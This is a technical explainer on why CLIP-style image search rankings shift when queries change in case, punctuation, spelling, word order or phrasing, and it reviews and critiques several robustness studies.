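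The experiments edited only the text. Blurring or cropping an image could also change its rank, and might do so more under some queries than others. The experiments also left out newer systems in which a large language model processes text and images together, and the paper suggests studying these in further work.

Tran and Rossetto used the ranking for the original query as the reference and didn't check whether its top frames matched the description. They therefore didn't measure accuracy, although some machine-written summaries of the paper mention a drop in it.

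They warn that unstable rankings could reduce users' trust in a search engine and that brittleness could make content moderation inconsistent. The first concern follows fairly directly from the results. The second is more speculative, because a moderation filter typically compares an image's score with a threshold or with its scores for other labels. An edit can reorder a million frames without moving any of them across a threshold, and the experiment didn't include a threshold.

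Apart from the baseline of 0.568, the results appear almost entirely in plots, so readers can see which edits and models do better but can't easily tell whether a difference is large enough to matter in practice. Tran and Rossetto have published their analysis code, so other researchers could recalculate the values and report overlap@10 for each edit.

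## How do capital letters, punctuation and typing errors reach the embedding?

An edit to a query can affect the ranking only if it changes the tokens, the numbered units that the tokeniser passes to the text encoder. Many CLIP-style models convert the query to lower case before tokenising it, so capital letters don't affect their rankings. A full stop adds one token, and a typing error usually replaces one token with several.

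### From characters to tokens

The usual tokeniser comes from OpenAI's original release of CLIP and is the default in OpenCLIP, an open-source library for CLIP-style models. Before splitting the text into tokens, it repairs garbled characters, decodes HTML codes, removes extra spaces and converts everything to lower case. Double spaces and capital letters therefore don't change the tokens.

Next, the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces. In the *CLIP tokenizer* code, a piece is a run of letters, a single digit, a run of other characters such as punctuation marks, or one of seven contraction endings, such as "'s" and "'d". The tokeniser drops the spaces between pieces, so "beach." and "beach ." give the same pieces.

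Under these rules, "12 dogs" and "1 2 dogs" produce the same tokens because every digit is a separate piece. If a user puts the word dog in single quotation marks, the opening mark and the d match the contraction ending in "she'd", which leaves "og" as a separate piece. The word stays whole in double quotation marks.

Byte-pair encoding then turns each piece into tokens. It starts from single characters and joins neighbouring units using an ordered list of 48,894 rules, built by counting frequent pairs in a large body of text. Common words therefore become single tokens. The full vocabulary has 49,408 tokens: 256 byte values, the same 256 marked as ending a word, one token per rule, and two markers for the start and end of the text.

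The order of this vocabulary is fixed, so the number of any single-character token follows from the code. The word "a" is 320, a capital "A" would be 288, and a full stop is 269. In *Is there a HF equivalent tokenizer?*, the Hugging Face user versae ran "A dog" through OpenCLIP's default tokeniser and got 320 and 1929 between the two markers. The 320 confirms that the tokeniser had changed the capital letter to a small one. The 1929 stands for "dog", which the 1,418th rule completes, early in the list as expected for a common word.

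| Query | Tokens between the start and end markers |
|---|---|
| a dog | 320 (a), 1929 (dog) |
| A DOG | 320 (a), 1929 (dog) |
| a dog. | 320 (a), 1929 (dog), 269 (full stop) |
| a d0g | 320 (a), 323 (d), 271 (0), 326 (g) |

In the last row, the typist has hit the zero key instead of the o next to it.

The finished sequence has 77 places. The tokeniser fills unused places with zeros and cuts off anything that doesn't fit. If a text already fills all 77 places, adding a full stop at the end has no effect, but adding a token near the beginning pushes out the last one. Search queries are rarely long enough for this to matter.

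### What a full stop changes

A full stop after "a dog on a beach" moves the end marker by one place:

| Position | Without full stop | With full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | dog | dog |
| 3 | on | on |
| 4 | a | a |
| 5 | beach | beach |
| 6 | end marker | full stop |
| 7 | padding | end marker |

CLIP's text encoder looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted average of information from the token sequence. Radford and colleagues restricted this average to the position itself and earlier ones.

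Because of this restriction, the full stop can't change the five words' vectors in any layer. It does change the vector at the end marker, which becomes the embedding.

It changes for two reasons. The end marker gets the position vector for place 7 instead of place 6, and its weighted average now includes the full stop. For one attention step, the average at the end marker is

$$o=\sum_j a_jv_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

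where $v_j$ is the information from token j and the score $s_j$ determines its weight $a_j$. Suppose the full stop gets a weight of a, and ignore the change of position for the moment. The new average is then

$$o'=(1-a)\,o+a\,v_{\text{stop}}$$

so the result moves a fraction a of the way from the old average towards the full stop's vector. With equal weights for all eight tokens, a would be 12.5%. In a query of 20 words, with one token per word, it would be about 4%. Trained encoders don't weight all tokens equally, so these figures only show that one extra token can make a noticeable difference in a short query.

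An experiment could separate the two causes by leaving the end marker at place 7 but giving the full stop a weight of zero. Any remaining change in the embedding would come from the position alone. If the position caused most of the change, almost any extra token at the end, not just punctuation, should have a similar effect.

Training could teach the encoder to cancel both effects, but CLIP's loss doesn't directly reward this and may even reward preserving them. On the web, captions with a full stop are perhaps more likely to be sentences from news articles, and those without one to be product names. If the matching photographs also differ, the full stop helps the model pair captions with images. This explanation is plausible, but supporting it would require a count of full stops in the training captions.

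*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a different way of producing the embedding. The text always occupies 64 places, including padding, and an extra attention layer combines the outputs from these places into one vector. A full stop replaces padding in one of these places. The text encoder also has the same architecture as the image encoder, which has no left-to-right restriction, so a full stop can probably change the vectors of the words before it too. Tran and Rossetto didn't test a SigLIP model, so their experiment doesn't show whether these differences make SigLIP 2 more or less sensitive to punctuation.

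### Capital letters and the choice of software

Some models don't use CLIP's original tokeniser. If a model's text encoder started out as a separate language model, such as XLM-RoBERTa, it needs that language model's tokeniser. OpenCLIP wraps these tokenisers in code that by default removes extra spaces but keeps capitals.

OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*, from a computer-vision project, contains a version of this wrapper with a comment that lowercasing would make a case-sensitive tokeniser "more robust but less sensitive to nuance". For example, lowercasing turns "Turkey in winter" and "turkey in winter" into the same query, although the first probably refers to the country and the second to the bird.

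A tokeniser that keeps capitals gives "beach" and "BEACH" different tokens. Words in capitals are rarer, so "BEACH" is also more likely to break into several pieces. Typing a query in capitals can therefore affect a model with this kind of tokeniser much like misspelling every word.

SigLIP 2 is a special case because its tokeniser distinguishes capitals but its training text contained none. *SigLIP 2* uses the tokeniser of Gemma, a Google language model, and converts all text to lower case before tokenising it. If a program skips the lowercasing, a capitalised query can contain tokens that never occurred in training, so the encoder has not learned what they mean.

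The same SigLIP2 model with the same weights could respond to capitals in one version of the Transformers library and ignore them in another. In 2025, Hugging Face's *SigLIP2*, the library's documentation page for the model, told users to lowercase their text themselves, but its sample code used the sentence "This is a photo of a Pallas cat." without a lowercasing step. By version 5.6.2, according to the page, the library lowercased text automatically.

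Software also differs in how it treats punctuation. In the Keras machine-learning library, *SigLIPPreprocessor* prepares text for SigLIP and SigLIP 2. By default, it lowercases text and removes punctuation, so a full stop has no effect. Hugging Face automatically lowercases, pads and truncates text for SigLIP 2 but doesn't remove punctuation, so the full stop stays.

| Software and tokeniser | Capitals by default | Punctuation by default |
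|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original CLIP tokeniser | lowercased | kept |
| OpenCLIP, wrapper for Hugging Face tokenisers | kept | kept |
| OpenCLIP, separate SigLIP tokeniser | lowercased | removed |
| Hugging Face, SigLIP 2 in 2025 | left to the user | kept |
| Hugging Face, SigLIP 2 in version 5.6.2 | lowercased | kept |
| Keras, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 | lowercased | removed |

OpenCLIP's separate SigLIP tokeniser is mainly for importing new vocabularies and, according to a comment in the code, is not normally needed. A SigLIP model in OpenCLIP may use the wrapper instead, and the model's configuration can change the wrapper's defaults. A study of how a model responds to capitals or punctuation should therefore name the software version and text-cleaning settings.

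### Which models can respond to capitals in the main experiment?

Tran and Rossetto report a high brittleness index for changes of case, which can only come from models that keep capitals. Judging by their tokenisers, these are probably LAION5B, which uses XLM-RoBERTa as its text encoder, and EVA02-L14, which uses Llama 3. The other four LAION models use CLIP's original tokeniser, which lowercases text, and FARE2-H14 very probably uses it too, since it is fine-tuned from such a model.

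versae provides some direct evidence that OpenCLIP does not lowercase text for LAION5B. OpenCLIP's tokeniser for this type of model gave "A dog" the same token IDs as XLM-RoBERTa's own tokeniser, which is case-sensitive. Llama 3's tokeniser also distinguishes capitals, although the program that runs the model could still lowercase the query first.

EVA02-L14 had one of the two lowest brittleness indices overall, so if capitals do produce a high index, that result probably comes mostly from LAION5B. One version of the paper is consistent with this, describing LAION5B as "remarkably more brittle" despite its lower instability. But that description covers more than case, and a model can also get a high index because small edits barely move its embeddings. LAION5B's role is inferred from the tokenisers and the text of the paper, and a breakdown of the index by model and individual edit would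 confirm or refute it.

The code for the index would be worth checking as well, because rounding could produce a high value where nothing has changed. In single-precision arithmetic, the computed distance between two identical vectors can come out as 0.00000006 instead of 0. If the code compares only the first 1,000 results and doesn't correct for the missing ones, two identical rankings have an instability of about 0.000043. With different queries 0.5 apart on average, the index would be

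$$\log\left(0.000043\times\frac{0.5}{0.00000006}\right)\approx5.9$$

This value is more than twice the 2.7 for the full stop in the earlier invented example, even though the edit has no effect. The paper shows no sign that this happened, but a program that divides by such small distances should explicitly exclude unchanged embeddings.

If the inference is right, the claim that CLIP is too sensitive to capitals doesn't apply to models with the original CLIP tokeniser. The finding about full stops is more likely to apply to them, because that tokeniser keeps punctuation.

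### How a typing error breaks up a word

The encoder receives "dog" as one token but "d0g" as three, for d, 0 and g. It has learned about these three tokens from other captions, such as those containing "3D" or "500 g". To recover the meaning, it would have to learn that this sequence stands for a dog, and few captions contain it.

Most typing errors involve only letters, so the tokeniser first keeps the word as one piece, and byte-pair encoding then determines how it breaks up. The example below uses four invented rules instead of the real 48,894. The # marks the end of a word, and the misspelling swaps the last two letters of "beach".

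| Rule | beach | beahc |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | b, e, a, c, h# | b, e, a, h, c# |
| join b and e | be, a, c, h# | be, a, h, c# |
| join c and h# | be, a, ch# | no change |
| join be and a | bea, ch# | bea, h, c# |
| join bea and ch# | beach# | no change |

The correct word becomes one token, but the misspelled word ends up as three. The second rule needs a c followed by a final h, and the last rule needs the result of the second. The tokeniser doesn't look for the nearest correct word. It never fails on a misspelling either, because every character has its own token, so the user gets no warning.

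The extra tokens also affect the rest of the query. In "a d0g on a beach", the words after the error all move two places to the right, and the encoder computes their vectors partly from the misspelled word. A typing error in the last word leaves the vectors of the earlier words unchanged, just as a full stop does. Errors near the beginning might therefore move the embedding further, but the end marker draws on every word directly, so the difference could be small. Sorting the results by where the typing error occurs in the query would be an easy way to check this.

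A query with a misspelled word can still work, because the other words describe much of the picture and the encoder may have learned common misspellings from web captions. This may help explain why typing errors changed the rankings less than dropped words or paraphrases did in Tran and Rossetto's experiment.

Some typing errors turn a word into another common, correctly spelled word, which the tokenizer doesn't break up. The f key is next to the d, so "a dog on a beach" can become "a fog on a beach". With a good encoder, the search should then return foggy beaches, because nothing in the query shows that the user wanted a dog.

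## Why do shortened, reordered and reworded queries return different images?

CLIP's text embedding depends heavily on which words a query contains and much less on how they are arranged. Leaving out a word or replacing it with a synonym therefore tends to change the ranking more than reordering the words does. The ranking often changes little even when a new word order changes the meaning.

### Why the loss permits a bag of words

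An encoder that treated a caption as a bag of words, a list of its words without their order, would give "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" the same embedding. CLIP's loss would penalize this only if a batch contained captions with nearly the same words in different roles. Such pairs are rare, even in a batch of 32,768 captions from the web. The words alone are usually enough to find the right caption, so training does little to make the encoder learn more than which words appear.

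An early experiment, *A Fistful of Words* (2021), removed word order from the training data by replacing the captions with bags of words. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues report in a 2022 workshop paper, *Can we train vision and language zero-shot classification models without syntax?*, that this did not significantly reduce accuracy in zero-shot classification, where a model picks the right category name for an image without having trained on that task. Balancing how often each word occurred even improved the results slightly on some datasets. But naming the main object in a picture requires little grammar, so these results don't show that word order matters as little when searching for a scene.

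*Winoground* (2022) tested word order. Each item has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. A model passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image test if it picks the right image for both captions. A model that guessed at random would pass each test 25% of the time. On the items with symbolic images, CLIP passed the text test 39% of the time but the image test only 4%. People passed the text test on 96% of these items and the image test on 93%.

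A result so far below chance fits the bag-of-words explanation. Two captions with almost the same embedding rank the images in the same order, so both retrieve the same image, which is wrong for one of them. An encoder that ignored word order completely would therefore never pass the image test, while random guessing sometimes would.

Winoground has only 400 items, and the category above has about 28. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) also argues that the items test more than word order. According to an analysis that *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites, 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning about the text and image, and 12.5% contain unusual text.

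Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, therefore built a much larger benchmark with simpler items from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects, attributes and relations. In one test, with 23,937 cases, a model chooses between captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". Another, with 28,748 cases, swaps attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 59% on relations, averaged over the types of relation, and 62% on attributes.

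### Why dropped words matter more than shuffled ones

A simple model of a bag-of-words encoder shows how the different edits should affect a query. Suppose each word has its own direction in the embedding space, at right angles to all the others, and a weight $w_i$. The encoder adds up the weighted directions and scales the sum to length one. Shuffling the words doesn't change the sum, so the distance is 0. Dropping a set D of words gives a cosine distance of

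$$d=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\sum_{i\in D}w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

Suppose that "person", "holding", "red", "umbrella" and "rain" each have a weight of 1 in the umbrella query, and that each "a", "in" or "the" has a weight of 0.2.

| Edit to "a person holding a red umbrella in the rain" | Cosine distance in the model |
|---|---|
| all words shuffled | 0 |
| keywords only | 0.02 |
| nouns only | 0.24 |
| nouns only, shuffled | 0.24 |
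| synonyms for "person" and "red", each with a cosine of 0.7 to the old word | 0.11 |
| the same synonyms, unrelated to the old words | 0.38 |

Unlike the last row, the row with a cosine of 0.7 does not assume right angles. Swapping in a synonym moves the embedding less if training has placed the two words close together, which happens only if they occur with similar images. "Crimson" may appear more often with fabrics and sunsets than "red" does, and the encoder can learn this difference.

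In this model, dropping a word also affects short queries more than long ones. Dropping one of three equally weighted words moves the embedding by 0.18, while dropping one of ten moves it by 0.05.

The model is consistent with Tran and Rossetto's finding that, under syntactic edits, removing words accounted for most of the change and shuffling the remaining words accounted for less. It fits their keyword queries less well, because a distance of 0.02 looks small next to the considerable drop in overlap they found when they cut queries down to keywords or nouns. Function words may have more weight in a real encoder than in this example, and removing them also shifts the position of every later word. A small distance can also change a ranking substantially, as the full stop example shows.

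### CLIP is only partly a bag of words

A pure bag-of-words encoder would return the same images for a sentence and a shuffled version of it. To test whether CLIP behaves this way, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the captions of 5,000 COCO images in several ways, used them as queries, and measured how often CLIP still ranked the right image first.

| Change to the captions | CLIP's recall@1 for images |
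|---|---|
| none | 0.301 |
| groups of three words reordered | 0.251 |
| everything except nouns and adjectives shuffled | 0.248 |
| nouns and adjectives shuffled | 0.244 |
| words shuffled within each group of three | 0.243 |
| all words shuffled | 0.205 |

With all the words shuffled, CLIP still found the right image about a thousand times as often as a random choice would, so most of what it needs for this task is in the words themselves. But it ranked the right image first about a third less often than with the original word order. On Flickr30k, a similar collection with 1,000 test images, recall@1 fell from 0.591 to 0.423. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal for most models, which understates them for CLIP.

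These losses are compatible with the near-chance results on relations because the two tests use different kinds of text. Shuffling all the words produces a string such as "eating the grass horse the", which is unlike the captions in CLIP's training data. Swapping "horse" and "grass" produces a normal sentence with a different meaning. Scrambled text lowers CLIP's performance, even though the model often can't use word order to match a normal sentence to the right picture.

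Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave CLIP an image with its COCO caption and four scrambled versions of that caption. CLIP chose the original 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so normal word order does raise its scores somewhat. A search engine user who types the right words in an odd order therefore gets worse results, yet spelling out who is chasing whom helps little.

The shuffling experiment also covers full sentences, which Tran and Rossetto left in order. But it measures recall rather than overlap, so it doesn't show how many of the other results changed.

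### What later work changed

If the loss permits bag-of-words behaviour because similar captions rarely share a batch, adding such captions should reduce it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with altered captions in every batch, made by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts of the true captions. They also added images similar to those already in the batch. NegCLIP ranked the original caption above the scrambled ones 86% of the time, and accuracy on relations rose from 59% to 80%.

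The increase on relations probably overstates how well NegCLIP uses word order to understand a picture. Its accuracy was 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", compared with 49% for CLIP. These two relations make up almost two thirds of the test cases but barely affect the average, which counts each relation equally. NegCLIP's accuracy fell from 56% to 29% on "behind" and reached 100% on "eating" and "sitting at".

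When the relation is "eating", a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" from the text alone because the sentence is odd. When the relation is "left" or "right", both word orders are equally plausible, so the model needs the image to choose between them. The altered training captions include sentences such as "the horse is drinking the grass", which may have taught NegCLIP to avoid implausible text. Alternatively, CLIP's image encoder may record left and right poorly, in which case better captions alone wouldn't help.

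*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) qualifies the original diagnosis by finding that the bag-of-words behaviour appears when CLIP compares texts with images, but not within the text or image embeddings taken separately. A text embedding can contain information about which colour belongs to which object even though its cosine similarity with an image embedding reflects that information poorly.

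So, contrary to the simple model above, two orders of the same words can have different embeddings. The difference can change the ranking without making it fit the new meaning any better. Tests therefore need to measure separately how much reordering changes the ranking and whether the new ranking fits the new meaning.

### Paraphrases of captions about people

Unlike shortening or reordering, rewording can replace every word in a query. Schlegel and colleagues measured how much rewording changes CLIP's results on Social Counterfactuals, a dataset whose captions describe people with varying demographic attributes, such as "A photo of a young female academic". They reworded the captions in three ways and compared the first 100 and first 1,000 images returned.

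In the first set, Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, paraphrased the whole caption under instructions to add nothing and leave nothing out. In the second set, only the opening words changed, for instance from "an image of" to "a picture of". In the third, GPT-5 supplied synonyms for one or both of the attributes ("young" and "female" in the example).

| Comparison | Overlap@100 | Overlap@1,000 |
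|---|---|---|
| "an image of" and "a picture of" | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| "an image of" and no opening phrase | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| original and synonym for the second attribute | 0.739 | 0.811 |
| original and synonym for the first attribute | 0.699 | 0.772 |
| original and free paraphrase | 0.642 | 0.733 |
| original and synonyms for both attributes | 0.631 | 0.726 |

A free paraphrase replaced about 36 of the first 100 images on average. Changing only two attributes in the caption had nearly the same effect. The words that describe the person thus seem to strongly influence the ranking, as one would expect from an encoder that relies on individual words.

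For the first set, Schlegel and colleagues generated two free paraphrases of every caption. The average overlap across all three pairs of wordings was also 0.642, so the results for the two paraphrases must have overlapped with each other about as much as with those for the original. If a developer had a language model rewrite every query once, the ranking would change, but two users with the same intention still might not get the same one.

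Removing the opening words "an image of" replaced about 21 of the first 100 images, and even changing "image" to "picture" replaced 11. Although these changes are smaller than those from the free paraphrases, the edits don't alter the description of the person in the picture. Schlegel and colleagues interpret the results as robustness, but their conclusion that phrases of this kind are not relevant to the embedding goes too far.

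These overlaps are higher than the very low ones Tran and Rossetto found for synonyms and paraphrases, but the two studies can't be compared directly because they used different collections and list lengths, and the Social Counterfactuals captions follow a narrow pattern. Schlegel and colleagues don't report overlap@10, which could well be lower than overlap@100, since Tran and Rossetto found that overlap rose with list length.

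The differences between captions about women and men were small, and neither group scored consistently higher. Free paraphrases gave an overlap@100 of 0.669 for women and 0.688 for men. Replacing both attributes gave 0.684 for women and 0.649 for men, and changing "image" to "picture" gave 0.897 and 0.900. The differences could come from the chosen words as much as from how CLIP represents women and men, because a synonym for "female" may be closer to the original word than a synonym for "male" is.

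### Correlations that don't fit the overlaps

Schlegel and colleagues also report Spearman correlations of 0.02 to 0.04 between the full rankings, which would mean that every paraphrase almost completely reorders the collection. They conclude that CLIP's full rankings are unstable, while its top results are moderately stable.

If the first 1,000 images stay nearly the same, the others are very unlikely to change places at random, though this is mathematically possible. The scores of all images come from the same two query vectors. If these are close enough to keep 93% of the first 1,000 images, they should also give similar scores to the rest.

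A rough calculation shows how large the discrepancy is. Suppose the collection has 170,832 images, the sample size Schlegel and colleagues give for their results, and each image's two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. An overlap@1,000 of 0.733 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.97, and an overlap of 0.925 to a correlation above 0.99. Real scores won't follow this distribution exactly, but they would have to depart from it to an extraordinary degree for the correlation to be as low as 0.03.

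The correlation also may not measure how stable the ranking is. Changing "image" to "picture" was the mildest edit, and it preserved far more of the top results than a free paraphrase did. If the correlation measured stability, this edit should have scored highest, but it scored 0.024, slightly lower than the paraphrase's 0.030.

One possible explanation is that the program compared the lists incorrectly. The published formula applies Spearman's correlation to the ranked lists of images. The correct calculation compares each image's rank in one list with its rank in the other. If the program instead received two lists of image numbers sorted by rank, it would compare the first number in one list with the first number in the other, and so on. The result would be meaningless because image numbers are only labels.

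Suppose one query returns images 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 and its paraphrase returns 5, 1, 4, 2, 3. Only two pairs of neighbours have swapped places, so the correct correlation between the rankings is 0.8. Correlating the image numbers position by position wrongly gives −1. In a large collection with arbitrary numbering, this faulty method would give a value close to zero even for small changes in rank.

The formula alone doesn't prove that the program made this error, because authors often write rank correlations this way. The code would show what the program calculated. The overlaps are usable evidence, but until someone recomputes the correlations, the claim that CLIP's rankings are globally unstable under paraphrase is not established.

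### One instruction in six phrasings

Paraphrases also affect searches that combine an image with text. In composed image retrieval, a user supplies a picture and an instruction such as "show me this in red". *PinPoint* (Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this task, created at Pinterest, with 7,635 queries and 109,601 images. Each query has six paraphrases of its instruction, which vary in length and in whether they are commands or questions. Language models wrote the paraphrases and people checked them.

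The benchmark has about nine correct images per query, and these are the same for all six paraphrases, so Mahadev and colleagues can measure how much result quality depends on phrasing. They use mAP@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when more of the first ten results are correct and when the correct ones come earlier. For each query, they subtract the worst phrasing's score from the best phrasing's score, then average these differences over all queries.

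| Method | mAP@10 | Average range over six phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta CLIP 2, image only | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Meta CLIP 2, text only | 0.031 | 0.087 |
| Meta CLIP 2, image and text combined | 0.044 | 0.114 |
| MagicLens-CLIP-L | 0.155 | 0.182 |
| MMRet-CLIP-L | 0.178 | 0.188 |
| MMRet-MLLM-S1 | 0.224 | 0.162 |

Meta CLIP 2 is a general CLIP-style model, while the MagicLens and MMRet models have additional training for composed queries. Even for the specialised models, the difference between the best and worst phrasing was about as large as the average score. A user can therefore get several good results or almost none, depending on how they phrase an instruction.

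The method in the first row of the table uses only the image and ignores the instruction, so all six phrasings should give identical results and a range of 0. The reported range is 0.037, so something other than the phrasing must have varied between the runs or in the scoring. This may have inflated the other ranges as well.

Mahadev and colleagues conclude that high-performing models are three to five times as sensitive to phrasing as basic CLIP models, and suspect that they overfit to particular phrasings. The factor seems to fit only a comparison with the image-only row. Compared with Meta CLIP 2 using both image and text, the specialised models in the table above have ranges only 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. (The abstract also gives a variation of 25.1% for the best models, which doesn't match any range in the paper's table of results.)

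A weak method also has less room to vary. A method that finds no correct image under any phrasing has a range of 0, but it isn't robust in any useful sense. The range for Meta CLIP 2 with combined input is 2.6 times its average score, compared with 0.7 times for MMRet-MLLM-S1, so the better model is much steadier by this measure. PinPoint is good evidence that phrasing matters in composed search, but weak evidence that more accurate models are more sensitive to it.

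### Traces of the writer in the embedding

Two people can also describe the same picture differently because they notice different things. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (Tao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined this with captions from three AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model described the same 10,000 images in response to three prompts that asked for increasing detail. A linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on the captions' CLIP text embeddings alone correctly identified which model had written a caption 94.14% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

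The embedding therefore contains a lot of information about the source of the text. But the captions differed in content as well as style, so this doesn't by itself show that CLIP responds to style. Gemini's captions contained about 5.2 basic colour words each, and GPT-4o's about 2.1. Gemini's also often mentioned the camera angle. A caption that gives the colour of a jacket contains more information about the picture than one that doesn't, so its embedding should be different.

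Other tests by Tao and colleagues support this reading. A separate classifier, given the captions themselves, still identified the writer more than 95% of the time after another language model had paraphrased them. Shuffling the words barely affected its accuracy, which was 99.42%, and reducing the captions to keywords still left it at 92.86%. Much of the signal must come from what the captions mention rather than from sentence structure.

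CLIP's limit of 77 tokens may also have affected the probe. Many of the captions were probably longer, since the prompts called for detail and allowed at least 1,024 tokens. A standard CLIP encoder would have processed only the beginning of these captions, where stock openings such as "This image shows" are most likely. Ordinary search queries are shorter and rarely begin that way.

A probe also can't show how much the writer's style affects a ranking. Suppose a style of writing adds a small vector $\epsilon u$ to the text embedding y. Ignoring the final scaling, which doesn't affect the order, the score of image i changes from $x_i\cdot y$ to

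$$x_i\cdot y+\epsilon\,x_i\cdot u$$

If $x_i\cdot u$ is the same for all images, every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, even though the probe would still detect the style perfectly. Style affects the ranking only to the extent that the images vary along $u$. Researchers could measure that variation by projecting a collection's image embeddings onto the directions the probe uses.

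### When the ranking should change but doesn't

An encoder can also react too little to an edit. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether CLIP lowers its score when a description gains a wrong detail. They took a short correct description, such as "a dog", added an object or relation that was plausible but wrong for the image, and called the result a half-truth. A model succeeds if it scores the short description higher.

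On COCO, CLIP scored a correct short description above the same description with a wrong detail added in only 34.0% of cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 40.2% when the added detail was a wrong object or attribute, and 27.8% when it was a wrong relation. In an earlier version of the abstract, Kargi and colleagues reported 40.6% overall and 32.9% for relations. The newer figures come from 509 comparisons that they checked by hand against the images.

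The bag-of-words explanation accounts for the difference between objects and relations. The wrong relations in the test have a changed verb or preposition, or their two objects swapped. In either case, the added words usually name a second object that is in the picture. If a photograph shows elephants near a log, "elephants away from the log" is false, but it contains the correct word "log". An encoder that mainly adds up words will score it higher than "elephants" alone.

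CLIP also doesn't simply prefer longer texts. Kargi and colleagues checked how often a model ranked a correct longer description first, the short one second and the half-truth last. CLIP did this in 18.9% of cases on COCO, hardly more than the 16.7% expected from random ordering. If it always scored longer texts higher, it would never have produced this order, because the half-truth is longer than the short description and would have ranked above it.

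The title suggests that half-truths break retrieval, but this test doesn't measure image search. It compares two texts for one image, while a search compares many images for one text. The difference can be decisive, as an invented example shows:

| Query | Photo of a dog on a lawn | Photo of a dog on a skateboard |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| a dog on a skateboard | 0.27 | 0.33 |

CLIP fails the half-truth test on the first photograph because the longer query gets a higher score than the shorter one, even though it describes the photograph incorrectly. But a search with the longer query still correctly ranks the dog on the skateboard first. Adding the detail raised the scores of both images, but raised the correct image's score more.

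Results from Kargi and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters in practice, because a large gain on half-truths barely changed accuracy in choosing images. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without additional training on correct and incorrect details. The additional training raised half-truth accuracy from 43.8% to 76.4%. On other benchmarks with closely matched captions and images, it raised average accuracy in choosing the right image for a text only from 39.4% to 39.8%.

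Winoground's image test is closer to what a search engine does, because it measures whether each of two captions retrieves its matching image. CLIP's very low score on this test is better evidence that search results can fail to reflect a change in a query's meaning.

### Which paraphrases preserve meaning?

A practical definition for a search engine is that two queries mean the same thing if exactly the same images satisfy both. By this definition, "an image of a young academic" and "a picture of a young academic" are equivalent. "A photo of a young academic" is not quite equivalent to either, because a drawing is a picture but not a photo. In a collection that contains only photos, all three are equivalent, so whether an edit preserves the meaning can depend on the collection.

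Schlegel and colleagues illustrate paraphrasing with "a woman carrying groceries" and "a lady holding shopping bags". In most collections, these phrases don't describe exactly the same images, because shopping bags may contain clothes and a woman can carry groceries in a box. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that synonyms don't always mean exactly the same thing, and that this may explain part of the change in results when attributes are reworded.

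Changing "image" to "picture" was the smallest change measured, and it replaced 11 of the first 100 images. This is the strongest evidence of instability, because the change shouldn't affect which photographs are correct, so the 11 replacements are a real inconsistency. A free paraphrase replaced 36 images, but some of them may have changed because the paraphrase meant something slightly different, so 36 is better read as an upper limit on the inconsistency in that test.

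Checking meaning automatically is difficult, especially for words that express relations. Kargi and colleagues used an AI model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to judge whether details meant to be wrong for an image were in fact wrong. It flagged 246 of 1,000 sampled, automatically written details as accidentally true. On 816 other decisions, it agreed with human annotators in 80.3% of cases about objects and attributes but in only 55.8% about relations. A similar check on paraphrases would be unreliable when a verb or preposition had changed.

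The human checks in the paraphrase studies are better but still limited. People verified all the PinPoint paraphrases, while Schlegel and colleagues checked the free paraphrases of only 100 captions. People comparing two sentences can also miss differences that a picture makes obvious, as with the folded umbrella that fits "holding" but not "under". In a stricter check, annotators would look at the images that appear in only one of the two result lists and judge whether each image fits both wordings. If it fits only one, the edit changed the meaning. The work would be manageable because nobody would have to label the whole collection.

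Distance in the embedding space can't replace such a check. In the simple bag-of-words model, "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" are at distance 0, although they describe different events. "A dog pursuing a cat" describes the same event as the first sentence but lies about 0.10 away from it, if "chasing" and "pursuing" have a cosine of 0.7, so no distance threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the swap. SugarCrepe++, a 2024 dataset, tests for this problem by giving each image two correct captions with different wording and one incorrect caption that closely resembles them. A model succeeds only if it scores both correct captions above the incorrect one.

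## Why can a small shift of the query embedding reorder so many images?

A small shift of the query's embedding changes the scores of all images, and many images near the top of a ranking have almost the same score, so small changes can reorder them. This reordering doesn't require anything unusual about CLIP's embedding space. In a simple model with a million images and normally distributed scores, moving the query by a cosine distance of 0.01 replaces about a quarter of the top ten images.

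### When two images swap places

Let y be the embedding of the original query, y′ that of the edited query, and δ = y′ − y the shift between them. The score of image i changes from $x_i\cdot y$ to $x_i\cdot y+x_i\cdot\delta$. If image i was ahead of image j, then j overtakes it when

$$(x_j-x_i)\cdot\delta \;>\; x_i\cdot y-x_j\cdot y$$

The right side is the gap between the two scores, and the left side is the difference between the two changes.

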